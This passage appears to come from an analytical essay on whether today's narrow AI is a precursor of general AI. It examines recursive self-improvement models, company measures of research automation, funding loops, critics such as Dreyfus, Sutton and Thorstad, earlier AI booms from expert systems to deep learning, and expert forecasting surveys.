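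Today's tool-using agents only partly fit Drexler's picture. When an agent answers a question about a protein by running a specialised prediction program, it is using a service. But the agent is a general-purpose language model, which reads the question, chooses the program and writes the answer. Drexler's report came out before such models dominated the field, and many readers concluded from it that developers would train a separate system for each task.

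Drexler's idea better matches how AI companies now organise their work. At Anthropic, one copy of the Claude model writes code, another looks for bugs in it and a third judges whether a coding session succeeded. The division of labour into bounded jobs that Drexler described is therefore appearing among copies of a model that was already general-purpose.

### When AI research speeds itself up

In the second route, systems that are good at coding and running experiments speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. This leads to general AI only if the gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and make AI broader, not just better at AI research.

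Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked out a condition for the first of these in their analysis for Forethought. They imagine that AI has taken over all AI research and that the supply of chips stays fixed, so all further progress has to come from software. They define software to include algorithms, training methods, data and the programs around a model, and count it as having doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful cognitive work.

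Their parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. If r is 2, doubling all the work ever done on AI software makes the software four times as good. Each new doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one. But the researchers are themselves AI systems, so there is also twice as much research capacity to do the work. This gives

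next wait = last wait × 2^(1/r) / 2 = last wait × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the last when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

| Doubling | Wait if r = 0.7 | Wait if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
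| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |
| All five | About 300 days | About 74 days |

If r is 3, the times between doublings add up to less than three months, however many doublings there are. In practice, r would fall and growth would slow as software approached its physical limits. If r is 0.7, growth slows from the start, but software still becomes about 30 times better within a year, so very fast progress just after full automation would not show that r was above 1.

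To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared past software progress with growth in research effort. They cite Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for related fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic problem. After allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4.

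They then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers also had more chips to experiment on each year. If progress depended on those chips, it would be slower with a fixed supply. They reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. Training a new model can also take months, though more efficient methods could shorten that. These replies are reasonable, but the range includes values on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from it whether progress would accelerate or fade.

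### The companies' own measures

AI research isn't fully automated yet, so evidence about the present has to come from how much of it AI does now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) give the most detailed figures. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports a later measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
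|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | More than 80% (May 2026) |
| How much faster Claude made a small model's training code | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| How often Claude chose a better next research step than a person did | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Less than 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
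| Days of agent work per day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation | Less than 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |

All five measures rose sharply, but none directly measures the speed of research. The training-code test sets a fixed goal, and a program can check the result. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster, so Claude is far better than people at this job. This doesn't show that Claude can decide which jobs are worth doing.

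The comparison of next steps comes closer to testing that kind of judgement. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the two choices. Because the person had chosen badly in every case, the 64% doesn't measure how often Claude would beat typical human decisions. The rise from 51% is more informative, since both models faced the same moments.

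In the automation index, Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Raj, Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that no standard method exists for such measurements, and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks.

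OpenAI's figure of 3.1 counts the time agents spend running, so an agent that spent eight hours pursuing a bad idea would add a full day to the total. In the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also found that high-level planning was still a tiny part of researchers' use of agents. Even so, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

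Anthropic also asked 130 research staff in March 2026 how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR's outside review of one of the company's risk reports cited research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. AI can also write a large share of a company's code while the amount of finished work grows much less, as at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

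### Research with and without a score

In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured success as the share of a performance gap that the supervision closed. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

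Agents did much worse without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for computing and full web access. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and the original researchers then reviewed it.

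The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Within ten hours, the agents had given up their most ambitious aims. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their papers didn't meet their own standard for success.

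The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The AI reviewers often made the same criticisms that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A human researcher who heard the same complaint so often would probably have changed the experiment.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. Newer models could do better. But weak engineering doesn't easily explain the contrast with the safety experiment, since the agents managed the engineering in both. In the paper projects, they failed to recognise that a line of research wasn't working and find a better one.

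Anthropic points out that most AI progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Automating that work could speed up research considerably even if people kept choosing the direction, though the remaining human work would limit the gain.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether AI research is already accelerating itself. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

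return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better software > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1, close to Eth and Davidson's r. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points when training becomes 2.7 times more efficient. The remaining quantity, the proportional gain in research productivity from each extra ECI point, therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

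The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. If AI had no effect on productivity then and multiplies it by four now, the average gain is

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% per point. To meet the condition, productivity would have had to rise more than tenfold over those 16 points. Because the fourfold figure comes from the staff survey and is probably too high, the conclusion might seem safe.

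The threshold is quite sensitive to the first quantity. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, which counts all parts of AI development, that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. With research effort still tripling, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, which is below the estimated gain. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding rose 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. That would lower the return and raise the threshold again.

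The finding that feedback isn't yet strong enough is therefore a best guess from poor data. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and think the gain per point has been increasing. They also don't contradict Eth and Davidson, who ask what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. People and scarce chips still hold back much of the process, so even if the loop is too weak now, it could become strong enough later.

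A rise in AI's measured abilities may not show when the self-improvement loop crosses the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that is above 1 when each improvement leads to a larger total improvement in the next round. In its model, the number can pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid while the number is below 1. The steady rise in the ECI since 2024 is consistent with a weak loop, but it can't rule out one that has recently become strong.

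### An acceleration that stays narrow

Even a strong loop might not lead to general AI, because the loop only requires AI to get better at improving AI software. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy, and their condition for acceleration doesn't include the broad ones. A system could keep getting better at speeding up training code while improving slowly at running a café.

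They think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably centre on tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as programming and mathematics. It could also be uneven within AI research, in which case one slow part would hold back the rest. Suppose two processes each account for half the computation used to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times more efficient would cut the total by just under half, and no further improvement to it could cut the total by more than half.

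The last step, from better AI research to broader AI, is the most likely to fail. Experiments on transfer give mixed evidence about whether this step would happen by itself. It could also happen through a discovery. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system trying only to raise benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. That discovery could remove several gaps that make today's models hard to call general. But finding it would probably require abandoning approaches that weren't working, which the agents in the two conference projects did badly.

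The systems now doing AI research are general-purpose language models, which also write legal summaries and lesson plans. Their research ability may be uneven, but a feedback loop of AI improving AI that starts with them doesn't show that narrow systems lead to general ones.

### Paying for research with narrow products

Narrow AI can also lead to general AI through investment. Companies sell AI products and spend the proceeds on chips, data and researchers to build broader models. Better models then bring in more money. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can operate inside a single company without visibly affecting the wider economy, and they consider it obvious that this is already happening.

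Higher spending improves models. Cunningham and colleagues use a relationship in which tripling the computing power for training adds about 7 ECI points. They cite an estimate that training computation has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, which would add about 9 to 10 points a year. The index has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. Computation would account for well over half of that rise if it kept growing at the old rate, but this is uncertain because companies disclose little about recent models.

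Where the money comes from is less clear. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, with Anthropic's growing faster, but outside investors still fund most of their spending. Many investors are presumably betting on much more capable AI. To that extent, they are funding today's products because of the prospect of general AI, whereas this route requires revenue from those products to fund the development of general AI.

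The products that earn money also often come from general-purpose models, so a chatbot subscription is a poor example of narrow AI financing general AI. Google's advertising business is a better example, because it relies on specialised systems that predict which adverts people will click, and its profits have helped to pay for Google DeepMind. Waymo's driverless cars are specialised too, but so far they have needed investors' money and have not produced a surplus for other research.

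This route could also stall if returns disappoint. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. There are physical limits too, as local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. More money lets companies build more of what they already know how to build, but if general AI needs a new idea, funding the search doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it.

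### The first step and the continuum

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought the field kept committing what he called the first-step fallacy. Researchers would build a program that did something impressive and call it a first step towards human-level intelligence, assuming that any such advance brought them closer to that goal. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

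The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell developed the point in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of her four fallacies about AI is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. People described Deep Blue, Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps along it. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the recurring obstacle to progress along this supposed continuum is common sense, the huge stock of unspoken knowledge that people use in every situation.

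This is a good objection to inferring from a new record in chess or coding that general AI must be closer. It also works well against Deep Blue, since further progress at chess would never have made it able to hold a conversation. Language models are a harder case for Dreyfus and Mitchell, because one family of models has gradually gained breadth, which would count as some progress toward general AI. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains on the scale developed by Hendrycks and colleagues.

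But both models scored zero for storing new memories, so models can improve overall without gaining one essential ability. A general increase in scores doesn't show that more progress of the same kind will produce every missing ability.

The objection has little force against the indirect routes. A crane helps to build a skyscraper without being an early form of one, and a coding system could help researchers to design a general AI that was nothing like it. Anyone arguing for an indirect route has to show that the system helps with the difficult part, but not that narrow and general AI lie on a continuum.

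### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered a different reason to doubt that specialised work leads to general AI. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their knowledge of each subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but search and learning on a larger scale later did better.

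If the pattern holds, many of today's specialised systems are temporary, and the work put into them will contribute little to general AI. The Mathematical Olympiad fits this view, since a general-purpose model reached the gold-medal standard a year after specialised systems narrowly missed it. Protein structure prediction fits less well. AlphaFold relies on learning, but its designers also built in knowledge about geometry and evolution, and methods based on AlphaFold still lead the field.

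Sutton's lesson is about how to build a system, though people often misread it as a claim about how broad the system should be. A very general method can still produce a narrow system, such as a program that learns chess from nothing by playing itself but can't do anything else. Sutton has since become sceptical of language models because they learn by imitating what people have written rather than from their own experience.

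His argument supports the investment route. If progress comes mostly from computing power, then any product that pays for chips contributes to later progress, even a specialised system that turns out to be a technical dead end.

### A different kind of system

Several researchers think general AI will need a different design. Yann LeCun argues that predicting text is a poor way to learn how the world works. He wants systems that learn a model of the world from sources such as video and use it to predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "AGI", argues that improving language models step by step won't produce human-level AI, although they could be useful parts of a larger system. Steven Byrnes expects general AI to come from learning methods closer to the brain's, and thinks these could need far less computing power than today's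 largest models.

The gaps in current models, especially the lack of lasting learning after training, give these views some support. But critics have often said a task was beyond language models shortly before a new model did it, and GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in unfamiliar games is hard to explain as imitation of text. Companies have also changed the models substantially by adding images, reinforcement learning and tools. If many more changes like these led to a general system, people would disagree about whether it was still a language model.

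Even if the critics are right that general AI needs a new design, present work could contribute to it. How much depends on which critic is right. If Goertzel is right, language models would become components of the general system, so today's work would lead to it directly. If LeCun is right, companies could reuse their chips, engineers and money even if they abandoned the models. If Byrnes is right, the present boom would contribute least, since a small group with a good idea might not need either the models or the enormous data centres.

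### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have given. He argues that good ideas tend to get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, that physical resources run out, and that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

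Computer chips are his most familiar example of ideas getting harder to find. By the 2010s, doubling the number of components on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Such a severe decline in research productivity doesn't necessarily mean that a self-improving process would slow down. Research effort doubled about four times over that period, while chip density doubled about 20 times, which puts r for chips at around 5. Forethought gives similar figures for hardware. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while r stays well above 1. Chips had no runaway growth because better chips didn't replace the people designing them.

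Thorstad's point about intelligence and computing power depends on the unit of measurement. On the ECI, capability rises by a fixed number of points each time computing power triples, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. But if five ECI points still correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, tripling computing power makes the horizon about 2.7 times as long, so the horizon grows nearly in proportion to computing power. Neither unit is obviously the right measure of intelligence.

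Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Eth and Davidson list ways around a shortage of chips for experiments, but nobody has tested them at the necessary scale, and Cunningham and colleagues consider such shortages among the best evidence against acceleration. Thorstad is right that supporters haven't shown that a runaway process would happen, but general AI doesn't require one. AI that doubled the speed of research for ten years and then stopped helping could still bring general AI forward by years.

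### A cause or just an earlier period

The three routes differ in how much today's narrow AI would contribute to general AI. It would contribute most through combination, because today's narrow systems would become parts of the general one. But combination is currently the least convincing route, since a general-purpose model coordinates the specialised tools. Without these tools, that model would be worse at predicting protein shapes but about as general as before.

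Automated research would also make the present period a cause of general AI, provided that the faster research produced broader AI and not just better research tools. There is already decent evidence that AI speeds up parts of the work. Even a modest speed-up would bring general AI forward, so a self-sustaining explosion isn't necessary. The evidence is weaker that the systems responsible are narrow.

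Investment is a weaker kind of cause. Money from advertising or chatbots may bring general AI sooner, but money from oil or insurance could do the same, so the contribution has little to do with the products being AI. If a small group eventually builds general AI with a new design that uses neither today's models nor the boom's money and chips, the present would be a precursor only in that it came first.

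## What followed earlier AI booms

People have announced AI booms several times before, and enough time has passed to see what some of them led to. The most useful comparisons are expert systems in the 1980s, game-playing and applied machine learning from 1997 to about 2010, and deep learning from 2012 to 2018. People disagree about whether general AI has arrived, so the best available test is what each boom contributed to today's general-purpose models.

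### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies a human specialist's rules. A knowledge engineer interviewed the specialist and wrote the rules down, and a separate program, the inference engine, chained them to reach a conclusion. When the system got a test case wrong, the engineer traced the chain back to the faulty rule and asked the specialist how to fix it.

Researchers at Stanford took the medical rules out of Mycin, an expert system that diagnosed blood infections, and kept the rest, including its inference engine, as a "shell" that could hold rules from any field. Expert systems therefore combined a general method with narrow products, as deep learning later did.

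The best-known example was XCON, which turned customers' orders for DEC's VAX computers into instructions for the factory. Historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that XCON started with 480 rules and that DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system. Typical estimates put investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985, according to Senator (2026) in *Implications for AI Research*. But in Software Memories' *AI memories*, a writer who dealt with the vendors at the time recalls a business that never grew very large but drew undue attention.

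Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford work, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. Of the 1980s projects, Douglas Lenat's Cyc came closest to treating narrow AI as a step toward general AI. Lenat planned to have people write down an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge, which he thought would take about 2,000 person-years. He expected that Cyc would then know enough to learn everything else by reading books and newspapers. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules without reaching that point, partly because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build.

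Some researchers were uneasy even at the height of the boom. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel held the year before. Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the big projects failed, companies lost interest and funding disappeared, an outcome some people were already calling the "AI Winter". He didn't think it was very likely. Another panellist, Roger Schank, had met a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies and believed that an expert system would be "just like a person". Schank worried most that the money was drawing people away from the hard scientific problems and into start-ups, which, if true, would mean the boom was delaying general AI.

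By the end of the decade, much of McDermott's worst case had happened. Companies had bought the software to save on experts and then had to hire new experts to maintain it. DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems by 1989. The systems were unreliable on cases slightly outside their rules, and they couldn't learn. Senator adds that even a successful system often did only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's time. Cheaper general-purpose computers also replaced the specialised ones that companies had bought to run the software.

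Rule-based programs survived inside database software and under new names such as "business logic", but they contributed little to language models. Language models developed from neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Neural networks had almost vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s, and one 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences.

The revival of neural networks depended on back-propagation, a method that adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. The best-known paper on it came out in 1986, the same year that attendance at AI conferences peaked, and its lead author worked in a psychology department. So a precursor of ChatGPT existed during the expert-systems boom but wasn't part of it. This makes expert systems the best historical case for the boom-only reading.

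### Deep Blue and applied machine learning

After the collapse, researchers set more modest goals. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who complained in 1991 of "a retreat into specialized subproblems". This specialized work was commercially successful. Over the next two decades, companies used machine learning to detect fraud, rank web pages and recommend products, and Brooks's company sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners.

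Deep Blue won its widely publicized chess victory in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with rules made for chess. According to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, those techniques had little relevance to other tasks, so Deep Blue is a good example of Dreyfus's first-step fallacy. Watson, which won *Jeopardy!*, also led to little further progress, and IBM lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on it.

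Work on speech recognition turned out to be more important. Many researchers had assumed that a computer would need a great deal of background knowledge to make sense of a sentence. From the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM relied on statistics instead. In simplified form, the program chose the word with the highest value of

P(sound | word) × P(word | previous word)

The first term is the probability that the word would produce the sound the program received. The second is how often the word follows the previous one in a large collection of text. "Flour" and "flower" sound the same, so the first term is about the same for both, but after "wheat" the second term is much higher for "flour".

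Large collections of digital text were hard to find at the time. IBM got 100 million words from legal documents that it had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. By 1984 it had a reliable speech recognition system with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, an ordinary home computer could transcribe continuous speech.

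Language models rely on the same kind of prediction, though they use a very different model and far more context. Jelinek's approach helped move language research away from handwritten rules, so this period contributed to general-purpose models. But IBM didn't classify his work as AI, and someone looking for progress towards general AI in 1997 would probably have looked at Deep Blue rather than dictation software.

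### Deep learning before ChatGPT

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to recognise what was in photographs. It was a "deep" network, with many layers of units, and it easily beat programs that used specialised algorithms people had been refining for years. It ran on graphics chips, which were made mainly for video games and could do many calculations at once cheaply.

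The same approach soon worked in one field after another. In a summer project at Microsoft that began in 2009, Hinton and two students had already matched a speech system that a large company had worked on for more than a decade. Other neural networks won contests in screening molecules for possible drugs and recognising traffic signs. DeepMind built systems that learned to play Atari video games, then built AlphaGo and later AlphaFold.

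AlphaGo shows how this boom differed from the earlier ones. It searched through possible moves, as Deep Blue did, but it judged positions with neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against itself. Unlike Deep Blue's chess rules, these learning methods were useful for other problems.

Much of what deep learning produced in these years carried over directly to language models. These models still learn by back-propagation and run mostly on graphics chips. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's models, in 2017. It relies on attention, a mechanism that lets a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input. Researchers had developed attention for machine translation, so work on a single narrow task produced a central part of the general-purpose models. Some of the people moved to language models too, including Ilya Sutskever,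 one of the students behind AlexNet, who later co-founded OpenAI.

This boom is the best historical case for the precursor reading because its contributions are specific and easy to trace, but it supports only a limited version of that reading. The methods carried over to later broad models, while the narrow products mostly didn't. Traffic-sign readers, for example, did not become part of ChatGPT. The products mattered mainly because they gave companies such as Google and Facebook a reason to invest billions of dollars in neural networks. Broad models also required a new design and a new way of training, and in 2012 nobody could have been sure that either would be found.

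### The claim in 2010, 2018 and 2020

People made versions of the claim during these booms. In 2010 the technology writer Aaron Saenz argued that a "jungle" of narrow programs would give rise to sentient machines. He was right that something broader would come, and it took only about 12 years. But it came from training single large networks on text, and had little to do with the collection of narrow programs he expected to produce it. His prediction of sentience can't be scored because there is no agreed test for sentience.

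In *The Four Waves of A.I*, Kai-Fu Lee (2018), an investor and former president of Google China, gave a well-known description of a narrow AI boom, but he didn't think it would lead to general AI. He wrote that AI had moved from an era of discovery to one of implementation, in which companies would apply deep learning to one domain after another, much as earlier generations had applied electricity. He expected this to transform the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution had. He saw "no known engineering paths" to general AI, which he thought would need dozens of big breakthroughs, and he counted only one in the field's 60 years.

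Lee was right that companies would use AI much more widely, but the era of discovery wasn't over. The transformer was a year old when he wrote, and ChatGPT came out four years later. He listed reasoning, planning, creativity and cross-domain thinking among the abilities AI still lacked. General-purpose models now have at least some ability in all four, and getting there didn't take dozens of breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning. Lee could reply that he was talking about fully general AI, and that his list also included common sense and self-awareness. Even so, he badly underestimated how soon AI would move beyond single domains.

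Ben Goertzel came closer to claiming that a boom in narrow AI would precede general AI. In 2018 he placed the field in the narrow stage. In 2020 he expected research to shift towards AGI, according to an interview quoted in Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?*, because deep neural networks would soon reach their limits and researchers would turn to other designs. He thought his own project could probably reach human-level AI in five to seven years with reasonable funding, and that Google's and OpenAI's work was leading to "intellectual dead ends".

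Goertzel correctly predicted that research would shift towards general systems, but he was wrong about why. It shifted because deep learning kept working, and the companies he had dismissed led the shift. His forecast about his own project is hard to refute because he can always say the funding didn't arrive. He also gave a wider range of five to 20 years for human-level AI, which runs until 2040.

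Poor forecasts like these are normal in AI. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted each other and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Muehlhauser (2016) examined the argument that the field's history of hype is a reason to discount present forecasts. That argument gives some reason to doubt people who say general AI is close, but a general rule of discounting bold claims would have made Lee's error worse, because he was already too cautious.

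### How much three cases can show

Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate of success. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a probability from a short record, makes the problem clear. After s successes in n cases, it gives the probability of success next time as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a success.

| What the boom has to have done | Successes in three cases | Estimate for the next boom |
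|---|---|---|
| Produced general AI | 0 | 20% |
| Supplied most of the methods behind general-purpose models | 1 (deep learning) | 40% |
| Supplied at least one important idea | 2 (deep learning and applied machine learning) | 60% |

The estimate triples from the first row to the last, although every row uses the same history. None of these figures is very reliable, because the rule also assumes that the cases are similar and independent, but they overlap. IBM's speech work began before the expert-systems boom and produced results after it, while back-propagation became well known in the middle of it. Someone who dated contributions by when the ideas appeared could credit the 1980s with much of what deep learning achieved.

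The booms also share a name more than a technology. At a meeting of expert-systems pioneers, recorded in Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), Burton Grad said people were using the same words as before, but whether they meant the same thing was "a whole different discussion". *Learning from Artificial Intelligence's Previous Awakenings* (2018) argued that much of the enthusiasm for machine learning had appeared earlier with expert systems. The enthusiasm may well have been similar, but machine learning has not collapsed the way expert systems did.

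Historians disagree about when some of the periods happened. Senator follows the usual account, in which a first AI winter lasted from the mid-1970s to 1980. But Haigh, in *Artificial Intelligence*, shows that membership of the main American computing society's AI group nearly tripled from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, which would be odd during a collapse. In an interview summarised by TWiT, he said that insiders applied the label afterwards, in the 1990s. Membership measures interest, not funding, so money could still have been tight. Ron Ohlander, a government research official on the 1984 panel, thought the boom might lead to a return to the conditions of four or five years earlier, which suggests that those years were leaner but not as severe as what came later.

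Hindsight distorts the record of past AI booms in two opposite ways. Successful techniques tend to lose the AI label, as reflected in the title of Phillips's (1999) thesis on 1980s start-ups, *If It Works, It's Not AI*. This makes past booms look less productive than they were. But once a technology succeeds, people also search the past for its precursors, and a generous enough search can make any earlier boom seem to have led somewhere. Neural networks were still marginal in 2010, and if they had stayed that way, few people would now call back-propagation a precursor of anything.

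Whether a boom ends in a crash is a separate question from whether its technology lasts. Internet shares collapsed after 2000, but the internet went on to supply the text that language models learn from, so a failed investment boom outside AI contributed more to these models than expert systems did. Senator cites one count that puts corporate investment in AI above $252 billion in 2024, and gives a figure of about $1 billion for expert systems in 1985. Even allowing for inflation, a crash now could be far larger than the one in the 1980s, and the methods could still survive it.

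A better guide is how much work it takes to extend a system to a new field. Each new expert system needed more interviews, more rules and more people to maintain them. With deep learning, a small team with enough data could often apply the same method to an unfamiliar field and do well within months. People could have noticed this difference without knowing how either boom would end. Today's general-purpose models look more like deep learning than expert systems by this measure, since one model can work in many fields from the start.

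However, the companies that sold expert-system shells could have made a similar case in 1985. Their software worked for any subject once someone had filled in the rules, but that turned out to be the main cost, and customers didn't want empty shells. Today's equivalent may be the tasks and answer checks that AI companies need to train a model well in each new field. The comparison with deep learning will hold up if that work gets cheaper as models improve. If every field keeps needing its own expensive preparation, the present will come to look more like the 1980s.

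## What experts, forecasters and AI companies say about the present stage

In 1985, some leading experts made confident predictions about where the expert-systems boom was heading that turned out wrong. Expert opinion about the present needs similar care, because surveys go out of date quickly, company leaders have products to sell, and well-known critics have earlier positions to defend.

### Surveys of experts

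Surveys mostly ask when general AI will arrive. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put that question to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, because the term "artificial general intelligence" might have tied the survey to one camp. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist.

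| Group | Answers | 10% (median) | 50% (median) | 90% (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

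The overall date of 2040 depends heavily on who answered. People at the AGI conferences, who were already committed to the idea of general AI, replied at a much higher rate than any other group and supplied 42% of the answers. Their median was 2040, compared with 2048 or 2050 in the other groups.

Respondents weren't asked whether the AI of the time was narrow. In the closest question, they picked from a list the research approaches that might contribute most to a high-level machine. Cognitive science was picked by 48%, compared with 40% for neural networks, 37% for faster hardware and 36% for large datasets. Most respondents didn't pick neural networks, hardware or data, the three that made today's language models possible. It isn't clear that this was a mistake, because no language model does most human professions yet and another approach might get there first.

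About 18% of respondents said that no method would ever contribute, but only 4% answered "never" when asked by what year the odds would be even. Unless the others skipped that question, some people gave a year for a goal they had said no method would ever help reach. Small differences between such dates shouldn't carry much weight.

The survey touched on the idea of an explosion by asking how soon after the first high-level machine another would greatly surpass every person in most professions. The median probability was 10% within two years and 75% within 30 years, and the most-cited authors gave 5% and 50%. But the question followed I. J. Good in putting the general machine first, so it didn't cover an explosion that precedes general AI.

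### How earlier forecasts have fared

Müller and Bostrom also collected results from older polls. In one, 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-quality research by 2045.

The first two forecasts were too cautious. Language models passed much harder exams well before 2030. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation, seemed nearly impossible for decades. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a version of the test in 2025, in which people talked for five minutes with the model and with another person, then guessed which was human. Five minutes is an easy version, but if it counts, the Turing test forecast was about 15 years too late.

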